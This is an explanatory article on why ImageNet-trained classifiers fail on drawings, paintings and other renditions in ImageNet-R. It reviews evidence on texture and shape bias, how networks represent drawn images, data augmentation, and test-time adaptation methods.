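A classifier that fails on drawings would be less of a problem if its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its chosen class, and it is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. *Beyond calibration* measures miscalibration by squaring the difference between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level and averaging the results. On ImageNet-R, the miscalibration was 0.009 for GoogLeNet, 0.091 for ResNeXt-50 and 0.200 for Inception. Inception was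 right on only 27.3% of the images, so with a value that large it was almost certainly much too confident. GoogLeNet was less accurate, at 23.3%, but its confidence was far closer to its accuracy.

Researchers can correct the average confidence afterwards by fitting a function that maps reported confidence to observed accuracy. This reduced the measured miscalibration of almost every network to zero. However, among images with the same corrected confidence, a network could still be overconfident on one group and underconfident on another, which the average conceals. This problem was pronounced for ConvNeXt Tiny, a newer convolutional network, on ImageNet-R, but all the networks showed little or no sign of it on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Visual inspection suggested that the groups differed in style or realism.

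### How well would people do?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of human accuracy on ImageNet-R. People might misclassify some of the images too, so it is uncertain how far classifiers fall short of human accuracy.

The nearest figures for human accuracy come from photographs. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best human labeller in an earlier study scored 97.4% on a sample of 1,000 ordinary ImageNet images, counting any acceptable label for an image as correct. The same person scored 99.0% on objects and 95.4% on organisms. ImageNet-R has more classes of animals than of objects, so people would probably make more of their mistakes on its animals.

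People do much worse when the photographs are hard. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) tested volunteers on ImageNet-A-Plus, a 200-class variant of ImageNet-A. The volunteers first studied three training photographs per class, which they could look at again during the test, and had to identify at least 90% of a sample of ordinary photographs correctly. Two of them still scored only 79.5% and 76.7%, though the classifiers did far worse. These scores can't stand in for human accuracy on renditions, because the images are hard due to partly hidden objects or unusual angles rather than a change of medium.

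If the 31 dog breeds have an average number of images per class, a person who got every dog wrong and everything else right would still score roughly 84%, compared with ResNet-50's 36.1%.

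## Why do drawings and paintings defeat these classifiers?

The best-known explanation is texture bias, the tendency to classify by surface pattern rather than by outline, as people do. A classifier with this bias might recognise an elephant mainly by its wrinkled grey skin, which a cartoon elephant doesn't have. A competing explanation is that photo-trained classifiers depend on small parts, such as eyes and wheels, which artists simplify or distort. Other researchers have looked for the network layers where drawings and photographs of the same object begin to produce different values. Most of these studies used images from outside ImageNet-R, so their explanations apply to it only by inference.

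### The cue-conflict experiment

In an ordinary photograph, a cat's outline and its fur both indicate a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the classifier used. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

They used style transfer, a technique that combines two images with the help of a trained network. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until the network's responses to it meet two conditions. In the deeper layers, the responses at each position must be close to those for the first image, which preserves the layout of the cat. The correlations between filters must also be close to those for the second image. If Fᵢ(p) is the response of filter i at position p, the program matches the sums

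Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

for every pair of filters i and j. Adding over all positions keeps a record of which patterns occur together but discards where they occur. The new image therefore takes on the elephant's wrinkles but keeps the cat's outline.

The outlines came from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The textures came from 48 other images, three per category. Animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, while textures for manufactured objects were often many copies of the object side by side. All four networks in the study classified every source image correctly. Geirhos and colleagues combined the outlines and textures into 1,280 cue-conflict images.

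Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that was meant to cut short any further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. (The study as a whole tested 97 people in nine experiments.) The usual summary of the results is the shape bias, which counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

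shape bias = outline answers / (outline answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9% and ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

The ratio leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the test on their own ResNet-50. It classified 48.4% of the images as the texture's class, 11.7% as the outline's class, and 39.9% as some other class.

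Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether different training images would change the bias. They built Stylized-ImageNet by redoing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The painting's brushwork replaces the original texture and is unrelated to the class, while the outline mostly survives. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the same network design can learn to use outlines if its training images require it.

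Classifiers seem able to do quite well on ordinary ImageNet photographs without learning how the parts of an object fit together. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small squares of the image. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's five best guesses included the right class for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. The same design, trained on Stylized-ImageNet, reached only 10.0% on stylised images.

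If classifiers rely most on texture, drawings should be hard for them. A line drawing of a leopard may show no fur at all, and a flat-coloured cartoon replaces the fur with areas of uniform colour. Both keep the outline that people use to recognise the animal but lose the texture that the classifier relies on most.

Geirhos and colleagues tested something close to this by converting their photographs to black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on the edge drawings. However, as they acknowledge, these images differ from the training photographs in almost every respect, so the networks may have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture. The group therefore turned to cue-conflict images, which keep more of the statistics of a natural image. These gave the clearest evidence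 of texture bias, but they resemble sketches less than the edge drawings do.

### Objections to cue conflict

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion of Geirhos and colleagues and raises three objections to their experiment.

Their main complaint is that the texture images also contain other cues. A "chair texture" includes the chairs' colours and pieces of their outlines, so a network that labels the image "chair" may have recognised a chair leg rather than the texture. This is a serious problem for manufactured objects, whose textures were often rows of whole objects, but less serious for fur or elephant skin.

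They also point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the outline appears only once. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all positions, so it receives more evidence for the texture's class. This could lower the shape bias of a network that gives shape and texture equal weight.

The last objection is that participants answered by clicking on icons that were simple silhouettes, which may have led those who were unsure to look for a matching outline. This could have raised the 95.9% for humans, but it can't explain the 22.1% for ResNet-50, which was not given any icons.

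Separate evidence suggests that the human figure is too high. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people identify the outline or the texture in images from the original set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for outlines but only 0.29 for textures. People may therefore have chosen the outline partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

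Kim and colleagues also found that the result depends on how many classes the network can choose from, as it does on ImageNet-R. When a set of convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's classes, they named the outline's class for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture's class for 21%. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages imply a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, so the networks favored texture in both cases, but much less strongly with the restricted list.

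### Removing one cue at a time

Instead of setting cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues removed one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They took 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Each piece is about 75 pixels wide, so it can still contain a whole head or wheel.
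- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but leaves strong edges mostly sharp.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test. They chose from written category names instead of icons and could also answer that the image was not clear. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each kept.

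| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture, but almost three-quarters when the fine shuffle broke up local shape. A classifier that used only very fine texture would have lost much less from the shuffle, because a 37-pixel piece of fur still shows the fur's texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a handle. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy the same network kept after the fine shuffle,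 so the network's design alone doesn't determine this dependence. But the modern methods may include masking out parts of the training images, which resembles the shuffle and could have prepared the network for it.

The table makes the comparison between texture and local shape look fairer than it is, because the filter is much weaker than the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues measured both on 800 ImageNet photographs, with nearly the same settings as in the experiment. By their measure, the filter left 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle left 18% of the shape. If the filter had removed four-fifths of the texture, ResNet-50 might have lost far more than a fifth of its accuracy. Shuffling also creates artificial straight edges between the pieces, which could mislead a network by themselves.

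Kim and colleagues accept that ResNet-50 doesn't depend strongly on texture, but they fault Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture and for still relying on ratios. Their own test shows the network each cue separately. The network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r over all the images that show this cue, where r is the rank of the right class among all of ImageNet's classes. They divide the sensitivity to texture by the sum of the two sensitivities. The result for ResNet-50 was 0.49, an almost even balance, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

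The even balance may be partly due to their choice of classes. They measured shape on ten classes that people identify by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and texture on ten others that people identify by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. ResNet-50 can evidently recognise an hourglass by its shape about as well as brain coral by its texture. We can infer little from this about which cue it uses for a flamingo, which has both a distinctive outline and distinctive feathers.

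### Preference and reliance

The two sets of results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Cue-conflict tests show which cue a classifier follows when two cues disagree (preference), while cue-removal tests show how much accuracy falls when a cue is missing (reliance). A classifier could follow texture whenever a strong texture is present and still do well without it, as long as the object's parts remain visible.

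Some of the dispute is also about words. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, although a single bottle is a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call the contour of each bottle local shape. Both groups conclude that ResNet-50 depends heavily on small regions of the image, but they disagree about whether the important feature of those regions is surface or contour.

The difference matters for renditions because each medium changes different cues. A pencil sketch has little texture to mislead a classifier, so how well the classifier works without texture matters more here than whether it prefers texture. The filtered photographs suggest that losing texture alone wouldn't be disastrous, but a sketch loses much more than they do. It has no shading and often no colour, and the artist may have reduced an eye to a dot. If ResNet-50 relies on local shape, it should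 find a simplified sketch much harder to classify than a careful drawing that keeps the contours of the parts.

An oil painting is closer to the cue-conflict images, because its brushwork adds a texture of its own to both the object and the background. A classifier that prefers texture should misclassify it even when the artist has painted every part accurately. A classifier that relies on local shape should recognize a dog in a realistic portrait but not in a loose, impressionistic one.

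A classifier that prefers texture might mistake a plush toy for another object made of similar fabric, such as a knitted flamingo for a mitten, because ImageNet photographs also contain that fabric. If the classifier relies on local shape instead, it might fail because the toy's details differ from the real animal's. The toy may have buttons for eyes and a felt beak, for example. Sorting ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-R by style and by the wrong class it chose would help separate the two explanations, but neither group did this.

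ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy on the filtered photographs, but only 39% of its ImageNet-200 accuracy on ImageNet-R. The two tests differ in their classes and in how the researchers chose the images, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that smoothing away fine texture accounts for only part of the failure on renditions.

### Where texture bias comes from

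Convolutional networks don't have to rely on texture more than shape. Hermann and colleagues used large letters made of small copies of another letter, and trained new networks to identify either the large letter or the small one. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the group looked for the source of the texture bias in how researchers train networks on ImageNet.

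One source of the classifiers' reliance on texture is random cropping, a routine step in training. The training program cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no outline, so fur is the more dependable cue. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the centre of each photograph instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

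They also altered the photographs during training, which is known as data augmentation. The table shows the results, in percent, as they added one change after another. ImageNet-Sketch, the source of many line drawings in ImageNet-R, tests how well the classifiers recognise drawings.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5 | 22.4 | 76.6 |
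| Colour distortion added | 25.8 | 28.1 | 76.9 |
| Blur added | 30.7 | 29.0 | 76.8 |
| Noise added | 36.1 | 29.8 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 30.9 | 73.5 |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2 | 30.4 | 72.0 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 30.5 | 71.1 |

The changes more than tripled the shape bias, but accuracy on sketches didn't rise in proportion. Colour distortion alone added 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, while raising the shape bias by only 6.3 points. The later changes together raised the shape bias by another 36.4 points but sketch accuracy by just 2.4. If texture bias were the main reason that ResNet-50 fails on sketches, these later changes should have helped much more. They also reduced accuracy on photographs, which may have hidden some of the benefit, since a network that is worse at recognising objects in general will also miss some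 in sketches. The early gain might have come from making the network less dependent on colour, which most sketches lack.

The network's design and its training task mattered less. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. A ResNet-50 first trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%, but one trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%.

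Hermann and colleagues also considered whether ImageNet's classes encourage classifiers to rely on texture, since many breeds of dog have similar outlines but different coats. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) reports a result that fits this idea. It compares an ordinary ResNeXt-50 with one whose filters cover a wider area, which is meant to favour shape. Both networks had learned from ImageNet, and the researchers retrained only the last layer on each new set of images. The network with wider filters was 3.1 points more accurate on sketches but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds. A classifier that ignored coats would lose a lot of accuracy on a test set with more than a hundred breeds.

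### How drawings are arranged inside a network

Besides looking at image properties such as texture and local shape, researchers can study the failure by comparing the classifier's activations for a rendition and a photograph of the same object, layer by layer, to find where they stop being similar.

Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, did this with 42 objects and VGG-16, an older 16-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each object appeared as a photograph without its background, as a line drawing with accurate contours, and as a rougher sketch with distorted contours. A professional artist made the drawings and sketches for the study. The network correctly named 79% of the photographs, 14% of the drawings and 2% of the sketches. People recruited online, who typed names without a list to choose from, scored 97%, 96% and 90%.

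The researchers then compared the three kinds of picture at several layers. For each kind, they measured how much the network's values differed between every pair of objects, which gives 861 differences. If a layer represents photographs and drawings in the same way, objects that have similar values as photographs should also have similar values as drawings, and the two lists of differences should correlate.

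The correlation between photographs and drawings rose through the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, and then dropped sharply. The drawings and sketches increasingly formed a cluster separate from the photographs. The late drop did not occur in an untrained VGG-16, so training on photographs probably causes it.

However, the drawings in this cluster were distinguishable from one another. A simple classifier trained on the late layers' values for drawings could tell whether a drawing showed a natural or a manufactured object, but one trained on photographs did no better than chance on drawings. The late layers seem to encode drawn objects differently from photographed ones, and the network's last layer has learned to use only the encoding for photographs.

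Retraining experiments support this account. Singer and colleagues kept the first ten layers fixed and retrained the rest on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. The network then did equally well on photographs and line drawings, though it still did poorly on the rough sketches, so the early layers must already compute most of what is needed to recognise an accurate line drawing. Hermann and colleagues found a similar pattern with cue-conflict images. A simple classifier could identify the outline's class from ResNet-50's last convolutional layer with 66.2% accuracy (chance was 6.25%). Its accuracy fell after the next step, which averages the values over the whole image.

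Singer and colleagues also tested a VGG-16 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. It named 50% of the drawings correctly instead of 14%, and its accuracy on photographs stayed at 79%. This is the most direct evidence that texture bias contributes to the failure on drawings, but it isn't conclusive, because stylised photographs look like paintings and so the network had also trained on images closer to renditions. Burgert and colleagues cite work suggesting that stylised images can make a network more robust whether or not they increase its shape bias.

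In *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, Boulton and Hall (2019) also argue that the problem lies in how networks represent objects. They trained an AlexNet on three of four media (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested it on the fourth. Giving the last layer fixed random weights and training only the layers before it raised the average accuracy from 67.7% to 70.0%. Two methods designed for this task reached 70.0% and 72.6%. If a random last layer works about as well as a trained one, the failure probably starts in an earlier layer. This agrees with Singer and colleagues, who place the change in the later layers but before the last one.

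Boulton and Hall also reproduce a plot in which pictures group more by medium than by class, but it is based on raw pixels, like Cai and colleagues' 2015 comparison, so it doesn't show what networks learn. Singer and colleagues' clusters are better evidence that trained networks group pictures by medium, although they come from one network and 126 pictures.

A more recent study suggests that the size of the problem depends on the network's training. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) used 24 items, such as a giraffe and a key, each shown as a photograph, a line drawing and a cartoon made of simple geometric shapes. For each picture, they ranked the 24 pictures in another medium by how close their values inside the network were to that picture's. A perfect network would always rank the matching item first, while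 random ranking would place it at 12.5 on average. The best network, DINOv3, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images, averaged 2.2. Networks trained to classify labelled images tended to do worst, but they also had the smallest training sets, so it is hard to say whether the training task or the amount of data held them back. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people would always match the items correctly.

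### Evidence from ImageNet-R itself

None of the experiments described so far used ImageNet-R. Two other studies did, and neither finds a single cause.

Khaitan and Banerjee compared the patterns of strong connections for different classes in ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and they report a similar result for a third network, InceptionV3. The average difference between classes fell from 0.365 on photographs to 0.064 on renditions. When they trained InceptionV3 on ImageNet with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers, the average difference on photographs was 0.012. The measure therefore seems to track something that networks learn about real classes.

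But it covers only fully connected layers, and ResNet-50 has just one, its last layer. The products that Khaitan and Banerjee examine in this layer add up to the class scores. If a network confuses renditions of different objects, the patterns behind its scores will be more alike. The shrinking differences therefore describe the failure more than they explain it.

One suggested cause is batch normalisation, which many networks use to rescale the values in each layer by averages computed from the training images. Averages from photographs may not suit drawings, and too many connections would then carry large values. This may contribute to the problem in ResNet-50, but it can't be the whole explanation. The vision transformer doesn't use batch normalisation, yet its classes also became less distinct. The VGG-16 that named only 14% of line drawings didn't use it either.

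The other study, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024), tests texture bias more directly by comparing 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. It measured each network's shape bias on the cue-conflict images and its average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a stylised version of the ImageNet test images. If texture bias were the main cause of the failure, networks with a stronger shape bias should have been clearly more accurate.

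Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias had only a moderate positive correlation with accuracy. Among those with it, accuracy peaked at a shape bias of around 50%. Even the moderate correlation may overstate how closely the two are related on ImageNet-R, because the average accuracy includes results on stylised photographs, which researchers make in much the same way as cue-conflict images. A network that does well on one could be expected to do well on the other, regardless of how it does on real drawings.

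Gavrikov and Keuper also filtered photographs to leave only fine detail. Networks that could still recognise some of these images tended to do better on the three sets of renditions, up to a point. Texture bias alone wouldn't predict this, but fine detail includes the sharp edges of drawn lines as well as texture, so the result fits the idea that local contours matter. Another ResNet-50, trained on 100 million additional images, generally did better than the ordinary one, but both had a shape bias of 21%.

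## Can training on photographs alone be changed to fix this?

Better training recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a range of changes to the standard ResNet-50, and the best combination lowered its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. That closes about a fifth of the 56-point gap in error between renditions and photographs.

| Change | Error on ImageNet-200 (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Points gained on ImageNet-R |
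|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ResNet-50) | 7.9 | 63.9 | |
| Attention layers (CBAM) | 7.0 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0 | 62.8 | 1.1 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 1.8 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 5.0 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 5.2 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 6.1 |
| Noise2Net | 7.2 | 57.6 | 6.3 |
| DeepAugment and Noise2Net | 7.4 | 56.0 | 7.9 |
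| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 10.7 |

The table gives one figure per method, so differences of a few tenths of a point, such as the one between DeepAugment and Noise2Net, mean little.

### Altering the photographs

Most of these methods are forms of data augmentation. The simplest, speckle noise, barely helps. It makes the picture grainy by multiplying each pixel value by 1 + x, where x is a random number from a normal distribution.

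AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting the image, reducing the number of colour levels or inverting the bright areas. It lowers the error on renditions by 5.0 points and slightly lowers the error on photographs too.

Style transfer repaints the training photographs in the styles of paintings, as in Stylized-ImageNet. It improves accuracy on renditions but lowers accuracy on photographs by a percentage point. The method isn't strictly training on photographs alone, because the brushwork comes from real paintings. But the paintings don't seem to be essential, since AugMix does nearly as well on renditions without them.

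Hendrycks and colleagues take these gains as support for the texture-bias explanation. Varied alterations make texture a less dependable cue, so the classifier has to learn others. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure the shape bias of these networks, and most of the alterations change more than texture. AugMix, for example, also changes colours, and in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, colour distortion alone brought most of the improvement on sketches.

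### DeepAugment and Noise2Net

DeepAugment gets more varied alterations by damaging a network that produces images. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such image-to-image networks: CAE, which compresses an image and reconstructs it, and EDSR, which turns a low-resolution image into a sharper one. The procedure for each is as follows:

1. Load the network's normal, trained weights.
2. Distort the weights with a random selection of operations, such as setting weights to zero, reversing their signs or flipping the filters.
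3. Pass a photograph through the network, and distort the values that the layers compute along the way, for instance by reversing the sign of some of them at random.
4. Save the resulting image with the photograph's original label.
5. Move on to the next photograph, with a 5% chance of drawing new weight distortions first.

The classifier then trains on the original photographs together with the distorted copies from both networks. The copies have strange colours and textures, but the object is usually still recognisable. The error on ImageNet-R was 60.3% with copies from EDSR alone, 58.5% with copies from CAE alone and 57.8% with both.

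DeepAugment alone gains 6.1 points and AugMix alone gains 5.0. Together they gain 10.7, almost the sum, so they seem to correct largely different errors.

Noise2Net is a variant that needs no trained image-to-image network. It passes each photograph through four blocks of the form

Block(x) = x + ε · f(x)

where x is the block's input, f is a small convolutional network with random weights, and ε is a random number between 0.375 and 0.75 that sets the strength of the distortion. The program draws new weights for every batch, and each image in the batch goes through its own random network. It can do this during training, whereas DeepAugment has to prepare its copies beforehand.

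Noise2Net does as well as DeepAugment, but it distorts photographs with a random image-to-image network instead of a trained one. A trained network could pass on something it had learned from drawings or paintings. Noise2Net's network has learned nothing, so its gain of 6.3 points is good evidence that a classifier can get better at renditions without any exposure to them, even indirectly.

### Larger networks, attention and more photographs

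ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, more than twice as many as ResNet-50, and its error on ImageNet-R is 5.2 points lower. A similar increase in size lowered the error of ResNeXt, another family of networks, from 62.3% to 57.5%.

However, larger networks are also better on photographs, which explains most of their advantage on renditions. ResNet-152 classifies 78.3% of the full ImageNet test correctly. The rough line fitted earlier to two standard models predicts 42.2% on ImageNet-R for a model with that accuracy. ResNet-152 scores 41.3%, so it does no better on renditions than its accuracy on photographs would suggest.

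Size and augmentation can be combined. With DeepAugment and AugMix, the large ResNeXt-101 had an error of 47.9% on ImageNet-R, the lowest that Hendrycks and colleagues report for a network without extra training data. Its error on ImageNet-200 was only 6.1%.

Adding attention to convolutional networks did not help much. CBAM and SE, two similar designs, are small modules that rescale a network's internal values using information from the whole image. In principle, this could help the network use an object's overall outline. CBAM improved performance on renditions by only 0.7 points, and SE made three larger networks 0.3 to 1.6 points worse on renditions but better on photographs. These results cover only convolutional networks, so they don't show how well vision transformers do.

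More photographs did not fix the problem either. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection, and then trained on ImageNet-1K gets about ten times as many labelled images, but it gained only 1.1 points on ImageNet-R. The same pretraining raised accuracy on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4%. Taori and colleagues also found that several ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an effective robustness on ImageNet-R close to zero or below it. These networks apparently need something other than more photographs, and pretraining on Instagram images, which include renditions, had a far larger effect.

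### Do gains on artificial distortions carry over?

Researchers have often tested robustness on synthetic shifts, which are photographs that a program has altered. The best-known set, ImageNet-C, contains the ordinary test images altered in 15 ways, including noise, blur and simulated fog, each at five strengths. Such tests are easy to create and precise, but they are a useful guide only if classifiers that do well on them also do well on natural shifts, which are unaltered images from a different source.

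Taori and colleagues found "often little to no transfer" of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts. They measured each model's effective robustness (its accuracy under a shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts) on both kinds of shift. The correlation was only 0.24 between effective robustness on corrupted photographs and on ImageNet-V2, and −0.05 between adversarial attacks and ImageNet-V2.

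Hendrycks and colleagues offered ImageNet-R as a counterexample, because training on artificial distortions clearly helped with it even though it is a natural shift, meaning that nobody altered its images to test a classifier. As a smaller example, they used 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's error on these from 58.7% to 51.7%, and the methods that helped with artificial blur generally helped with real blur too.

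Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R to their own tests. Across all models with a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNet-R correlated only weakly with robustness to corruptions (0.35) and to adversarial attacks (0.30). But among models with a robustness method other than adversarial training, the correlation with robustness to corruptions was strong (0.76). This group includes the DeepAugment models, which have unusually high effective robustness on both tests, so a few models may account for much of the correlation.

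The same analysis confirmed that DeepAugment with AugMix works on ImageNet-R, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points for ResNeXt-101, slightly more than for ResNet-50. It had no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes.

Hendrycks and colleagues can therefore still claim that artificial distortions sometimes help a classifier handle a natural shift, and by a useful amount. This is compatible with the claim by Taori and colleagues that a good score on artificial distortions doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere. The other experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues fit both claims.

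In one of those experiments, which used the storefront photographs, augmentation hardly changed ResNet-50's error on the pictures from France. The error was 56.7% without augmentation, 55.4% with AugMix, 59.1% with DeepAugment and 59.3% with style transfer. ResNet-50 without augmentation had lost little accuracy on pictures from the older camera, so there was little for augmentation to recover. AugMix lowered the error on those pictures by 0.6 points, while DeepAugment raised it by 2.6.

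Photographs of clothing gave a similar result. When Hendrycks and colleagues changed the viewpoint, the zoom, the size of the garment or how much of it was hidden, ResNet-50's average precision fell from 77.6 to 55.1. The best augmentation raised precision on the changed photographs only to 57.3, and it raised precision on the original kind by about as much.

This is probably because the distortions resemble some shifts more than others. A distorted photograph, like a painting, alters an object's colours and local patterns but keeps its outline mostly intact. A bakery in France may differ from one in Mexico in its architecture and signs, and smearing or recolouring a photograph doesn't reproduce those differences.

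### Learning from the test images

Another approach leaves the original training alone and lets the classifier adjust itself during the test. This is called test-time adaptation. The classifier sees the test images without their labels, so it can't compute the usual loss. Most methods use its uncertainty instead, measured by the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy is zero when the classifier gives one class a probability of 1. It is 0.69 when two classes have 50% each, and 6.91 when all 1,000 classes are equally likely. A method called Tent lowers the entropy by slightly changing the classifier's weights after each batch, usually only those in the normalisation layers. Making the classifier more confident may also make it more accurate if its best guess is right often enough.

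This can fail badly, because the easiest way for a classifier to become certain is to give every image the same label. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) shows this happening when Tent adapts to one image at a time, and traces the problem to images whose predictions have high entropy. An earlier remedy, EATA, skips those images, but on photographs with heavy noise it learned from only about 10,000 of 50,000 test images.

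REALM keeps the uncertain images and gives them less weight. For each test image, it does the following:

1. It computes the classifier's probabilities and their entropy, H.
2. It compares the probabilities with a running average from earlier images, and skips the update if the two are too similar. This makes it harder for the classifier to settle on one label.
3. It replaces H with a function ρ(H) that rises more slowly as H grows.
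4. It changes the adjustable weights slightly in the direction that lowers ρ(H), and keeps the changes for the next image.

With the settings for ImageNet, the function is

ρ(H) = λ · (2 − α)/α · [(1 + H / (λ(2 − α)))^(α/2) − 1]

where α controls the function's shape and λ its scale. REALM adjusts both as it goes along, starting from α = 0.15 and λ = 2.76. The slope of ρ sets the weight of each image. At the starting values, an image on which the classifier is completely undecided has 45% of the weight of one on which it is certain, whereas EATA would ignore it.

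On ImageNet-R, REALM raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 40.8% to 42.5%. The starting figure is higher than the usual 36.1% because this ResNet-50 uses group normalisation, which rescales each image's values using averages from that image alone rather than from the training photographs. The change of network therefore added 4.7 percentage points, while REALM added 1.7. The network may also have differed in other details of its training, but the result fits the suggestion that averages computed from photographs work poorly on drawings.

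### Adaptation since 2025

Later methods have larger reported gains. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) introduces SAR², an extension of SAR. SAR skips uncertain images and looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the entropy, which makes adaptation more stable. SAR² adds a constraint on the network's internal values. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-R when the methods adapt to one image at a time.

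| Method | ResNet-50, batch normalisation | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.2 | 40.8 | 43.1 |
| Tent | 0.6 | 42.2 | 40.5 |
| EATA | 0.6 | 42.3 | 52.5 |
| SAR | not reported | 43.9 | 53.1 |
| SAR² | not reported | 49.9 | 62.8 |

SAR² gained 9.1 points on the ResNet-50 with group normalisation, while REALM gained 1.7 from the same starting accuracy. Tent and EATA reduced the ordinary ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, to about the accuracy of random guessing among 200 classes. Batch normalisation layers can't compute reliable averages from a single image, so both methods fail on the network that researchers most often use as a baseline.

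These figures come from the people who developed SAR and SAR², who had every reason to tune their own method well. The comparison by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*, is less open to this objection, because their own method, CAZO, did not win on ImageNet-R. They ran it and eight earlier methods on the same vision transformer, with the same batch size and learning rate. (They also repeat the mistaken claim that ImageNet-R contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, but this doesn't affect their measurements.)

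Without adaptation, the transformer scored 59.5%. DeYO, a method that doesn't rely on entropy alone, reached 68.0%, followed by CAZO with 64.4% and Tent with 63.9%. T3A, which adjusts only the last layer, lowered accuracy to 55.4%. DeYO also lowered accuracy, from 75.4% to 73.5%, when it adapted to the ordinary photographs in ImageNet-V2. Every method used the same learning rate, which may have lowered some of the scores.

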